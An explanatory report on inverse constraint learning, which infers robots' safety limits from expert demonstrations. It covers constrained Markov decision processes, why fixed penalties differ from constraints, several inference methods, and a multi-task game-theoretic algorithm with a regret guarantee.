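# Learning shared and context-dependent constraints from demonstrations of many tasks

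## Goals, constraints and learning from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers the limits people keep to from recordings of them carrying out tasks. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward, and much of its motivation comes from robotics. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a kitchen example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. If you asked a friend to make toast or clean the dishes, you would be surprised if they broke some of your plates along the way. The rule against breaking plates is unspoken and applies whatever the chore. A household robot would need the same rule but would not start with it.

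Engineers can write some limits down directly, such as a cap on the torque in a robot's joints. A rule like "do not break the plates" is harder to write, because someone has to express it in terms of what the robot senses and does. Kim and colleagues point out that users also easily forget to state rules that any human helper would take for granted. Reward functions are hard to write too. Hardly anyone could write out the function that a good driver maximises, so the usual approach is to record good drivers and infer the function from what they do. Kim and colleagues infer limits from demonstrations in the same way, and they rely on having demonstrations of varied tasks. If the recordings only show people making toast, nobody opens the dishwasher, and it is unclear whether opening it is forbidden or just irrelevant to the task. Adding recordings of people washing up shows that opening it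 is allowed.

This raises three questions. Can demonstrations of many tasks reveal which constraints always hold? Can they reveal which hold only in some contexts, as when a wet floor calls for slower steps? And would an agent that learned its constraints this way follow people's priorities better than one with a hand-written lexicographic order, where a lower-ranked objective is used only to choose among options that are best on every higher-ranked one? All three answers depend on the difference between a goal and a constraint, which is more precise in mathematics than in everyday speech.

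### Rewards, costs and thresholds

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s* (where the robot stands, what it holds, where the plates are), the agent takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A reward function *r* assigns a number to every pair of state and action. Kim and colleagues use "task" to mean a reward function. Making toast and washing up, for example, share the kitchen, the robot and the physics, and differ only in *r*. A policy π specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state.

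Take any function *f* of states and actions. The value of a policy under *f* is the total it can expect to accumulate up to the last step, *T*:

J(π, f) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + f(s₁, a₁) + … + f(s_T, a_T) ]

If *f* is the reward *r*, this measures how well the policy does the task. If *f* is a cost function *c* that is high whenever a plate breaks, it measures the expected breakage. Many authors multiply the term for step *t* by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below one, so later steps count for less.

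There is a second way to write the same quantity, and much of the theory of learned constraints depends on it. The occupancy measure of a policy says how often the policy visits each pair of state and action. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the factor in front scales the total to one over an endless run. Up to that scaling, J(π, f) is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) f(s, a) over all pairs, so reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. If one policy breaks 0.2 plates an evening and another breaks none, an agent that tosses a fair coin between them each evening breaks 0.1 on average. Geometrically, every policy becomes a point, and a ceiling on cost becomes a flat boundary with the permitted policies on one side.

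A constrained Markov decision process adds such ceilings to the model. It has one or more cost functions cᵢ, each with a threshold εᵢ, and the problem is now to

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, cᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every i.

Constrained reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that solves this. The threshold decides how strict the limit is. If costs never fall below zero, a threshold of zero gives a hard constraint: a policy with any chance at all of breaking a plate fails it. A threshold of 0.01 plates an evening gives a soft one. As Liu and colleagues note, a soft constraint permits even very costly states, provided the chance of reaching them is small enough to keep the expected cost under the threshold. It bounds the average evening and says little about the worst. Soft constraints are nonetheless the natural choice where chance plays a part, because there even careful experts sometimes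 break a plate. (Kim and colleagues let costs run from −1 to 1. A threshold of zero in their notation is therefore not a hard constraint, since negative costs in one place can offset positive costs in another.)

A common way to solve the problem is to turn the threshold into a price. The agent maximises an ordinary reward, *r* − λ*c*, in which the multiplier λ says how many points a unit of cost takes away. After each round of training the algorithm compares the expected cost with the threshold, here written δ, and corrects the price:

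λ ← max(0, λ + η (J(π, c) − δ))

with η as a step size. If the policy breaks too many plates, λ rises. If it stays well inside the limit, λ falls and the agent can attend to the toast.

### Inferring a goal and inferring a limit

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. In a common version, the algorithm alternates between finding the reward function on which the expert outscores the learner by the widest margin and adjusting the learner's policy to close the gap, until no candidate reward gives the expert a higher score than the learner. The demonstrations rarely determine a unique reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstrations, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Even a sensible reward function blends everything into a single score. From recordings of someone making toast,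 the method might learn that toast is good, broken plates are bad and dawdling is slightly bad, but the score would not show which of these still apply to washing up.

Inverse constraint learning, which Liu and colleagues call inverse constrained reinforcement learning, usually takes the task's reward as known and infers only the constraints. It infers them from cases where the expert passes up something that would have earned more reward. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent seeks the shortest path from a start to a goal. With no constraints, the program computes the direct path. The expert's recorded path deviates from it, so the program marks a region on the direct path as forbidden and plans again. It repeats this until the planned path matches the expert's. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,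 built an early method of this kind, which infers behaviours that are "expressly forbidden or infeasible" by adding forbidden states one at a time.

Researchers make the large assumption that the reward is known because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many different combinations of reward and constraint would otherwise fit the same demonstrations. For example, someone who never fries anything may be forbidden to use the stove, or may dislike fried food. Even when the reward is known, demonstrations of a single task usually fit several constraints equally well, including one that forbids everything the expert happened not to do.

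### Why a limit is not a low reward

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that machine learning in general should not replace constraints with a fixed penalty, as happens when an agent is trained to maximise *r* − λ*c* with λ chosen once. A fixed λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to reduce *c* by one unit, but not the level of *c* that results. If a robot loses 50 points for each broken plate, the number it breaks depends on what else earns points. A limit of one broken plate a year is easier to oversee, because people can check whether the robot meets it, report the result and argue about the limit. Finding a coefficient that produces the wanted level takes trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find a suitable one for a neural network that had to have at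 least half of its parameters at zero. The paper accepts that quantities people would willingly trade off can stay in the objective.

Sometimes no coefficient works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂; from either of those it may stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The agent solves this exactly by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which puts it in each place a third of the time.

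We can now try to get the same behaviour from fixed rewards, with one point for each step in R₀, w₁ for each step in R₁ and w₂ for each step in R₂.

- If w₁ and w₂ differ, the best policy neglects the place that pays less.
- If they are equal and above one, the agent does best to settle in R₁ or R₂ and stay there.
- If they are equal and below one, it does best to return to R₀ at every second step. That leaves half its time for R₁ and R₂ together, and they need two thirds.
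- If both are exactly one, every place pays the same and every policy is optimal, the right one along with all the wrong ones.

The difficulty is general. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) discusses the "scalarization fallacy". A problem with fixed weights always has a deterministic best policy, but the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise. Adjusting λ during training does not fully solve this. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps updating its multipliers while it acts, its behaviour over time meets the requirements and comes close to the best attainable reward. They also show that if the updates stop, the policy at that moment is not guaranteed to be a good one.

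How the agent behaves when the task changes matters more for learning from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The shorter route passes through a certain state and gives a reward of 10, while the longer one avoids that state and gives 9. The experts always take the longer route. A learner can explain this by a constraint that forbids the state, or by a penalty on it of a little over 1, say 1.5. Both explanations reproduce the demonstrations perfectly. If the reward for the longer route then drops to 8, an agent with the constraint still takes that route. An agent with the penalty takes the shorter route, which gives 8.5 after the penalty, and so enters the state that the experts always avoided. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds the same trade-off in a theoretical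 analysis. Correcting the reward to account for the limits takes fewer samples than learning a constraint, but the corrected reward may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment.

Whether the penalty misled the agent depends on why the experts avoided the state. If they merely disliked it, they would also cross it once the detour became bad enough, and treating it as a constraint would be the mistake. The demonstrations in the example are consistent with both explanations. Calling something a constraint is a claim about how people would act if the stakes changed, so demonstrations recorded under one set of stakes cannot confirm it.

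Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether learning constraints requires different methods from learning goals. If the class of candidate cost functions contains every positive multiple of each cost *c* in it, a separate search for the multiplier λ is redundant, because λ*c* is already a candidate. Under some further conditions, the whole problem reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, the simpler method did as well as earlier ones or better.

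That result concerns fitting the demonstrations of one task, so it does not guarantee that the fitted penalty is safe to reuse in another. In the example of the two routes, a penalty just over 1 was enough before the change, but afterwards it must be more than 2. The tasks share a cost function and a threshold, but the penalty needed to enforce them depends on the task. Kim and colleagues therefore let the multiplier differ between tasks while keeping the cost function the same, and they cite this as one reason why plain inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled recordings falls short.

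### Different goals and different limits

Liu and colleagues distinguish three settings in which the data come from more than one expert. In the first, the experts pursue different rewards under the same constraint, which the learner has to find. In the second, the experts are under different constraints, and the learner has to work out which limits apply to whom. Recordings from an open road, for example, may mix cars, vans and trucks, driven by both cautious and bold people. In the third, several agents cooperate or compete at the same time, so each agent's behavior makes sense only in light of what the others are doing. This report covers the first two settings, in which the learner can treat everyone else on the road as part of the environment.

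The survey describes constraints shared across experts, while Kim and colleagues describe constraints shared across tasks. This makes no difference to the learner as long as the reward varies while the constraint and the workings of the environment stay fixed. Recordings of ten people doing one chore each are then as useful as recordings of one person doing ten. But if one of the ten people does not mind breaking a plate, the constraint is no longer shared, and the pooled recordings no longer support a rule against breaking plates.

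Limits can also vary with conditions, even for the same agent. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway. A driver can leave a small gap to the next car in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but the same driver needs a larger one in bad weather, or at speed on an emptier road. If the recorded state includes weather, speed and traffic, a single cost function can cover every case. It can assign no cost to a ten-metre gap in a slow queue and penalise the same gap in fast traffic in the rain. Formally, that is one constraint shared by every driver. If the state omits the weather, the same recordings seem to show some drivers who keep a ten-metre gap and others who refuse to, and the learner has to guess at a hidden difference between them. Even with a complete state, the learner needs varied data, because recordings made only on dry days contain no evidence about the gap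 that drivers keep in the rain.

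## What demonstrations of one task leave open

Suppose a household robot has to carry the post from the kitchen to the front door and can take three routes. Crossing the living-room carpet has a reward of −2, the hallway has −3 and the garden path has −4. The robot knows these rewards. It watches a person do the job many times, and the person always takes the hallway. The carpet would have earned one point more, so there is presumably a rule against walking on it. The demonstrations don't show whether the garden is also banned, because someone allowed to use the garden path would still choose the hallway for its higher reward.

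A robot that adopts the garden ban has learned an over-conservative constraint, one that forbids safe behaviour because nobody happened to demonstrate it. How easily this happens depends on how the robot infers constraints from demonstrations. It can look for the constraints that would make the demonstrations most probable, or for better options that the person passed up.

### Bans that make the recordings more probable

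Scobee and Sastry take the probabilistic approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They borrow a model of imperfect choice from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person follows a path ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

if the path breaks no constraint, and with probability zero if it does. R(ξ) is the total reward along the path. Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all permitted paths, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β describes how closely the person sticks to the task: at β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach a perfect optimiser. The formula holds exactly only where actions have predictable outcomes.

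The method gives every candidate constraint the same prior probability and searches for the one that makes the recordings most probable. The rewards of the recorded paths are fixed, so a constraint can raise their probability only by shrinking Z, which means removing paths that are possible under the model but that nobody took. Maximizing this probability alone always favours the most restrictive constraint, a ban on every state and action missing from the recordings.

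This is why Scobee and Sastry add bans one at a time. In each round, the algorithm bans the state, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability without ruling out any recorded path. Finding the best combination of bans is computationally hard, but after *i* rounds this greedy search is guaranteed to have removed at least 1 − (1 − 1/*i*)^*i* of the probability that the best *i* bans would remove, a share that never falls below about 63%. The search stops when the next ban would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted paths differ from the recorded ones, by less than a chosen threshold. Each drop in the divergence equals the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration.

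With β = 1, the three routes give these figures:

| Routes still allowed | P(carpet) | P(hallway) | P(garden) | Gain in log-likelihood per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | – |
| Hallway and garden | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.09 |
| Hallway only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

The algorithm bans the carpet first, because the model predicted that people would use it two-thirds of the time. Banning the garden as well brings a smaller gain. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, the algorithm would ban the garden too. With a threshold of 0.5 it would not, but only because the garden's reward is one point lower than the hallway's. If the garden's reward were −3.2, the gain from banning it would be 0.60, and the algorithm would ban it even at 0.5. The threshold therefore cannot, in general, separate forbidden routes from ones that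 are merely worse.

The experiments show the same tension. On a simulated 9-by-9 grid, with 100 demonstrations, Scobee and Sastry recovered the true constraints except for a forbidden diagonal move that no sensible agent would have made anyway. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and more demonstrations reduced them. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints could fit the data closely even though many were false, so a close fit does not show that the constraints are correct.

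They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program had already learned the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and banned three places that were clear. Lowering the threshold to catch the missed cells could have added more false bans.

### Better options that nobody took

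Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, observe instead that if an expert has found the lowest-cost safe path, every lower-cost path that respects the known limits must break an unknown one. The cost here is what the task minimises, such as path length. It is a reward with the sign reversed, and it is separate from the cost function *c* that defines a constraint. The known limits include the robot's physics, its controls and the required start and goal. In the example, the expert's hallway route has a cost of 3 and the carpet route has a cost of 2, so the carpet route must be unsafe. The garden route has a cost of 4, so the demonstration provides no evidence about whether it is safe.

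For real robots, the set of paths with lower objective values is far too large to list, so the method samples from it with a procedure called hit-and-run. The procedure starts from one path in the set, picks a random direction in the space of paths, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats. Over time, the samples cover the set evenly.

The next step is to locate what is wrong with these paths. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell a value of 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. An integer program (an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers) then looks for an assignment that meets two requirements:

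- every cell on a demonstrated path is 0;
- every sampled cheaper path contains at least one cell with the value 1.

A long unsafe path provides little information by itself, because any of its cells could be unsafe. The method therefore also resamples short stretches of a demonstration while holding the rest fixed. If moving a single point improves the path under the task's objective, that point's new position must be unsafe.

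Many assignments usually satisfy the program, so the method tests each undecided cell by setting it to safe and checking whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. The garden would not be guaranteed unsafe, because one solution marks it safe and another marks it unsafe. Chou and colleagues call their estimate "conservative" because, under suitable conditions, it never marks a safe state as unsafe. This is nearly the opposite of an over-conservative constraint, which rules out safe states.

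They also prove a limit on how much of the unsafe set anyone can learn this way. Suppose the robot moves at most a distance Δx in one time step. Then every state that the method can guarantee to be unsafe lies within Δx of the boundary of the unsafe set, however many demonstrations the learner has. To conclude that a particular state is unsafe, the learner must know that all the other states on the path are safe. These include the states immediately before and after it, so the unsafe state is at most one step from a safe one. If the robot's path is continuous, the only states the method can guarantee to be unsafe are on the boundary itself.

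That would matter little if the learner always recovered the whole shell, because a robot with steps of that size cannot jump over it. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on what the learner can recover. When the demonstrator seeks the shortest path, for instance, no path is shorter than a straight line, so a demonstration that runs straight along the edge of a forbidden area reveals nothing about that edge. To fill in the rest, Chou and colleagues add a prior assumption, such as that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. This improved the maps in their experiments but carries no guarantee.

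A small experiment shows how much paths shorter than the demonstrated ones contribute. A 5-by-5 grid has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. The true set is U-shaped, and the learner sees up to four demonstrations, each the shortest safe path between two cells.

| Demonstrations seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible unsafe sets, using only the safe paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
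| Possible unsafe sets, using cheaper paths as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three candidates differ only in two cells. No further task of this kind could distinguish them, because no better path passes through just one of those cells.

These inferences depend on the expert being good at the task. If the person takes the hallway out of habit, the inference about the carpet is wrong. Chou and colleagues' method can allow for a known margin of error. If the expert's path may cost up to 50% more than the best safe path, only paths with a cost below 3/1.5 = 2 count as unsafe. The carpet route has a cost of exactly 2, so the robot would no longer learn anything about the carpet. The method can also make errors when it samples a continuous path at separate moments. For example, a low-cost path might cross the carpet and then a harmless flower bed. If the sampled points skip the carpet,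 the program can mark the flower bed as unsafe. In Chou and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car, the method marked safe cells near the obstacle as unsafe, which their theory predicts and bounds.

### Learners that expect too much variety

Many later methods keep the probabilistic approach but replace the list of bans with a neural network. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the likelihood of Scobee and Sastry. Liu and colleagues describe the network in this line of work as estimating how likely each action in each state is to be permissible. The learner still alternates between planning and revising its constraints, but each update now raises the estimate for places the experts visited and lowers it for places the learner's own policy visited, and these changes cancel where the two overlap.

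The policy in these methods usually maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied its behaviour is:

J(π, r) + (1/α) H(π)

When outcomes are predictable and H measures the variety of whole paths, the best policy chooses a path with probability proportional to exp(α R), so α plays the same role as β above. Liu and colleagues give good reasons for the bonus: people often settle for satisfactory options, and a policy with some randomness models imperfect experts better.

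The same randomness makes over-conservative constraints more likely. Once the robot has ruled out the carpet, a policy that maximised reward would take the hallway every time, as the expert does, leaving no difference for another constraint to explain. A policy with α = 1 takes the garden path 27% of the time. The expert never does, so the next update moves the garden towards being forbidden, even though the difference comes from the policy's randomness and not from a rule the expert follows.

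The size of the effect follows from the formula. Once the carpet is out, banning the garden gains log(1 + e^−β) per demonstration.

- At β = 5, close to a perfect optimiser, the gain is 0.007 and almost any threshold would stop the ban.
- At β = 1 it is the 0.31 of the example.
- At β = 0.2 it is 0.60, which is more than the 0.51 gained by banning the carpet in the first place. Any threshold low enough to admit the true rule then admits the false one as well.

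This follows from the model, but only when the model assumes an expert who is more erratic than the real one. If the person really chose as loosely as β = 1 implies, the absence of the garden from 20 recordings would be strong evidence of a ban, because it would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their notation because they assume the reward function already has the right scale, so an error in that scale produces this mismatch between the assumed expert and the real one.

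Researchers have tried other ways to limit what the learned constraints forbid. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty that keeps the learned cost sparse. Liu and colleagues also describe a method by Peng and Billard that identifies the most reliably infeasible behaviour before training a classifier, so that the network does not treat everything the policy visits as unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), which also uses an entropy bonus, is more cautious. It trains the agent to value actions in undemonstrated states below those in demonstrated ones, on average, while leaving room to find actions that lead back to safety. This is reasonable for an agent that has strayed into unfamiliar territory, but it still penalises the garden for being unfamiliar.

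### Counting only improvements as unsafe

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies the earlier idea of higher-reward paths to simulated robots whose physics the learner does not know. Its method, CF-KKT, assumes the reward is known and learns the constraint from safe expert demonstrations alone. It first learns from these demonstrations to predict how the robot moves. It then takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, randomly perturbs the actions 64 times and simulates the results. A simulated path counts as unsafe only if it earns more reward than the expert's actions would have earned from the same starting point.

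The comparison includes an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step. Without it, a path that collects reward early but ends in a bad state could look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is a perfect optimiser and the predictions are exact, any path that passes the test must break the constraint at some step, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. Random perturbations produce many detours like the garden path, but the filter discards them because they earn less than the expert.

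The method's second component uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations that the best solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies. Roughly, a constraint should have no influence on an expert who is well inside its limits, so if a small change in the expert's behaviour would have raised the reward, the expert must be right at the edge of a constraint. Applying the conditions to the demonstrations helps to place the boundary between safe and unsafe.

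Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in four simulated mazes with hidden forbidden regions. They measured the overlap between the learned and true regions as a share of the area that either covers. The average was 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method for learning constraints from a fixed set of recordings. ICSDICE also had extra recordings that might contain violations. But the comparison labelled the same 15% of the map as unsafe for every method, so the scores measure whether the region is in the right place, not whether a method forbids too much.

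Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, each with a hidden limit on something like speed or joint angle. With the learned constraint, robots broke the limit 34.6% to 96.8% less often than with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, where violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps. They learned the constraint without unsafe data, as the paper's title says, but to train the robots' policies afterwards, they started with a dataset that contained violations and filtered out whatever the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

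Zhang and colleagues also tested for over-conservative constraints. They took recorded behaviour of mixed quality and compared the share that each learned constraint would permit with the share that the true constraint permits. They then repeated the test with each component of the method alone.

| Robot and hidden limit | True constraint | Simulated improvements only | KKT conditions only | Both |
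|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 0.774 | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.681 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 0.632 | 0.000 | 0.890 | 0.528 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 0.453 | 0.000 | 0.586 | 0.241 |
| Cheetah, position | 0.512 | 0.000 | 0.394 | 0.360 |
| Walker, forward speed | 0.259 | 0.000 | 0.692 | 0.203 |

With simulated improvements alone, the learner ranked safe and unsafe states fairly well but set the safety threshold so high that it permitted nothing. The cheetah then broke no limits but got a total reward of −3, compared with 2,338 with the full method. With the KKT conditions alone, the learner usually permitted too much. The combination came closest to the true constraint on average, but it still permitted too little on all five tasks, and for the hopper only about half of what it should have.

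One possible cause is that training raises the average constraint value over all 24 steps of an improving path, including any safe ones, while the proof shows only that at least one step is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues defend this by checking the simulated paths against the true limits. Between 92% and 100% of the selected paths contained a violation, and between 75% and 100% of the individual states on them were unsafe. The hopper, which has the most over-restrictive constraint in the table, had the lowest percentage of unsafe states of the five.

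The method also depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward function with a neural network trained to predict its values, the cheetah's violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 per 1,000 steps. They fell back to 51.1 when the network also learned the slopes of the true reward. But getting those slopes requires knowing the reward function in some detail, so the result does not extend to people whose goals are unknown.

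### A second task through the garden

Filtering for improvements stops a robot from treating the garden path as evidence of a ban, but it does not establish that the garden is safe. The robot must still decide whether to go there. Recordings of a second task can settle the question, for example if they show people in the same household crossing the garden because it is on the best route to bring in washing from the line.

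If both tasks share one set of constraints, their log-likelihoods add up. A ban on the garden still gains 0.31 for each recording of the post, but it gives every recording of the washing a probability of zero, and so a log-likelihood of minus infinity, which no number of post recordings can offset. In the integer program of Chou and colleagues, the washing recordings fix the garden's cells at 0. The evidence against the carpet is unaffected, since the washing takes nobody near it. Kim and colleagues build on the same principle with a game between one constraint and a policy for each task.

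Demonstrations of ten more errands for which the garden is a detour would not help show whether the garden is banned, so formal conditions must cover which tasks are demonstrated as well as how many. A learner can also seek out useful tasks instead of waiting for them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that generates new demonstrations specifically to learn the constraint, because existing methods may need a large number of them.

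Scobee and Sastry's method assumes that every demonstration respects the constraints, so a single demonstration can correct a constraint that was inferred by mistake. But it can also remove a real constraint. If one person cuts across a forbidden garden to save time, the robot will conclude that crossing the garden is allowed.

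## A game between one constraint and one policy per task

The evidence in the garden example was a better route that the person passed up and a second task that took people across the garden. Kim and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence in one algorithm, which treats inverse constraint learning as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. One side proposes a constraint and scores when the learner's policy incurs more cost under it than the expert does. The other side responds with the policy that earns the most reward within that constraint. When there are several tasks, each has its own policy, but they all share one constraint.

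Earlier methods generally look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. Kim and colleagues consider recovering the true constraint exactly too strong a goal, because the learner would have to know the cost of every action in every state, including states that no task would lead to. They instead look for the constraint that best separates the expert from policies with higher reward.

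### The game for a single task

Suppose the learner knows the reward *r* and has recordings of an expert policy π_E. It also has a set *F* of candidate cost functions. One of them, c*, is the true one, but the learner does not know which. A cautious learner would accept a policy only if it is at least as safe as the expert under every candidate:

J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in F

The expert's own policy passes this test, so the best policy that passes it earns at least as much as the expert. As an optimisation problem, the learner's aim is to

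minimise J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) subject to max over c in F of [J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)] ≤ 0.

The condition is an inequality because there is no harm in being safer than the expert. Methods that imitate an expert would require equality.

A multiplier λ turns the condition into a price, as in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning. The learner chooses π to minimise the following expression, and an opponent chooses c and λ to maximise it:

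J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) + λ [J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)]

If the policy is less safe than the expert under some candidate, the opponent can pick that candidate and raise λ without limit, so the learner has to avoid such policies. Because J is linear in the function it adds up, the terms combine into

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ].

Here the opponent moves first, by choosing *c*. Kim and colleagues assume that the set of policies and the set of candidate constraints are both convex and compact, so the order of play does not change the value of the game. With *c* fixed, finding π and λ is a constrained reinforcement learning problem. Choosing *c* is like choosing a reward function in inverse reinforcement learning.

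The outcome of the game depends heavily on *F*. If *F* contains every cost function with values between 0 and 1, then for each state-action pair it includes a function that equals 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. The learner therefore can't visit any pair more often than the expert does. Since both policies make the same total number of visits, the learner has to visit every pair exactly as often as the expert, and the game reduces to imitation. With a narrower *F*, such as one containing only limits on speed, the learner can do better than the expert.

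### Playing in rounds

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary candidate c₁ and repeats two steps. In round *i* it

1. finds the policy πᵢ with the highest reward among those with J(π, cᵢ) ≤ J(π_E, cᵢ);
2. chooses as cᵢ₊₁ the candidate that maximises (1/T) Σⱼ [J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c)] − R(c), where the sum runs over all rounds so far.

*T* is the number of steps in a run, and R(c) is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the choice of c from changing sharply between rounds. This update rule is called "follow the regularised leader". The threshold in the first step is the expert's cost under the current candidate, so the learner does not need to know the true threshold.

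In the example of the post, suppose each candidate assigns a cost between 0 and 1 to each route, and c₁ assigns zero cost to every route. The robot takes the carpet, which the expert never does, so the next candidate assigns a positive cost to the carpet. The expert's cost under that candidate is zero, which makes the threshold zero, and the robot switches to the hallway. The robot and the expert now behave alike, so a rule based only on the latest policy would have no reason to keep the carpet's cost, and dropping it would send the robot back to the carpet. Summing over all rounds prevents this cycle because the evidence from the first round still counts.

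Neither the robot nor the expert goes into the garden, so it adds nothing to the sum, and the regulariser leaves its cost at zero. This is only true if the policy maximises reward exactly. With an entropy bonus, the learned constraint would again wrongly forbid the garden, and Kim and colleagues give this as a main reason for using more than one task.

### A guarantee for the demonstrated task

The guarantee rests on a quantity called regret. Write gᵢ(c) = J(πᵢ, c) − J(π_E, c) for the extra cost of the learner's policy in round *i* under candidate *c*. After *N* rounds, we can ask which single candidate would have given the highest total and compare that total with what the chosen candidates c₁, …, c_N achieved. The average shortfall per round and per step is the average regret, ε̄:

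ε̄T = (1/N) [ max over c of Σᵢ gᵢ(c) − Σᵢ gᵢ(cᵢ) ]

A rule is "no-regret" if ε̄ tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Follow-the-regularised-leader is no-regret here because the payoffs are linear in *c*.

The theorem states that at least one of the *N* constraints, used with the expert's cost as its threshold, produces a policy π with

J(π, c*) ≤ J(π_E, c*) + ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r).

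In other words, the policy gets at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint, which the learner never observes. The proof has four steps.

1. The expert meets its own threshold under every candidate, so the expert's policy is always among those that the constrained problem chooses from. The best of them earns at least as much.
2. Each πᵢ meets the same threshold, so gᵢ(cᵢ) ≤ 0 in every round.
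3. The true constraint is one of the candidates, so its average of gᵢ(c*) cannot exceed the average for the best single candidate. By the definition of regret, that average is ε̄T plus the average of gᵢ(cᵢ), which is at most zero. The average of gᵢ(c*) is therefore at most ε̄T.
4. If an average is at most ε̄T, at least one of the numbers in it is too.

(One line of the proof in the paper's appendix has the difference in the third step the wrong way round. The theorem needs it in the order given here.)

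None of these steps requires the expert to be good at the task. The theorem only compares the learner with the expert, so an expert who does the task badly but safely is good enough. The method of Chou and colleagues, by contrast, needs an expert who is optimal or within a known margin of optimal. The drawback of comparing only with the expert is that the learner may break as many plates as the expert does.

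The theorem does not identify which of the *N* constraints is good, and the learner cannot check because it does not have c*. Kim and colleagues return the constraint that does best on validation data. An alternative that follows from the third step is for the robot to pick one of the *N* policies at random before each run. Its expected extra cost is then the average of gᵢ(c*), so it satisfies the bound without identifying the best policy. But this produces a mixture of policies for one task and no single constraint to use on another.

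The bound also grows with the length of a run. With 1,000 steps, an average regret of 0.01 still allows 10 units of extra cost. The theorem also does not rule out an over-conservative constraint. A rule that bans both the carpet and the garden leaves the robot in the hallway, where it matches the expert's reward and safety. The false ban does harm only once the robot has another task.

### One constraint for all the tasks

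In the multi-task version there are *K* tasks, each with a known reward rᵏ and recordings of an expert πᵏ_E. The workings of the environment and the constraint are the same throughout. The game becomes

max over c, min over π¹…πᴷ, max over λ¹…λᴷ of Σₖ [ J(πᵏ_E, rᵏ − λᵏc) − J(πᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc) ].

There is one cost function *c*, while each task has its own policy and its own multiplier. The algorithm runs as follows.

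1. It discards every candidate under which any expert's total cost is above zero.
2. For each task, it finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost under the current candidate is at most zero.
3. It adds up the differences between learner and expert over all tasks and all rounds so far, and uses the same no-regret rule to choose the next candidate from those that survived the first step.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for *N* rounds and returns the constraint that does best on validation data.

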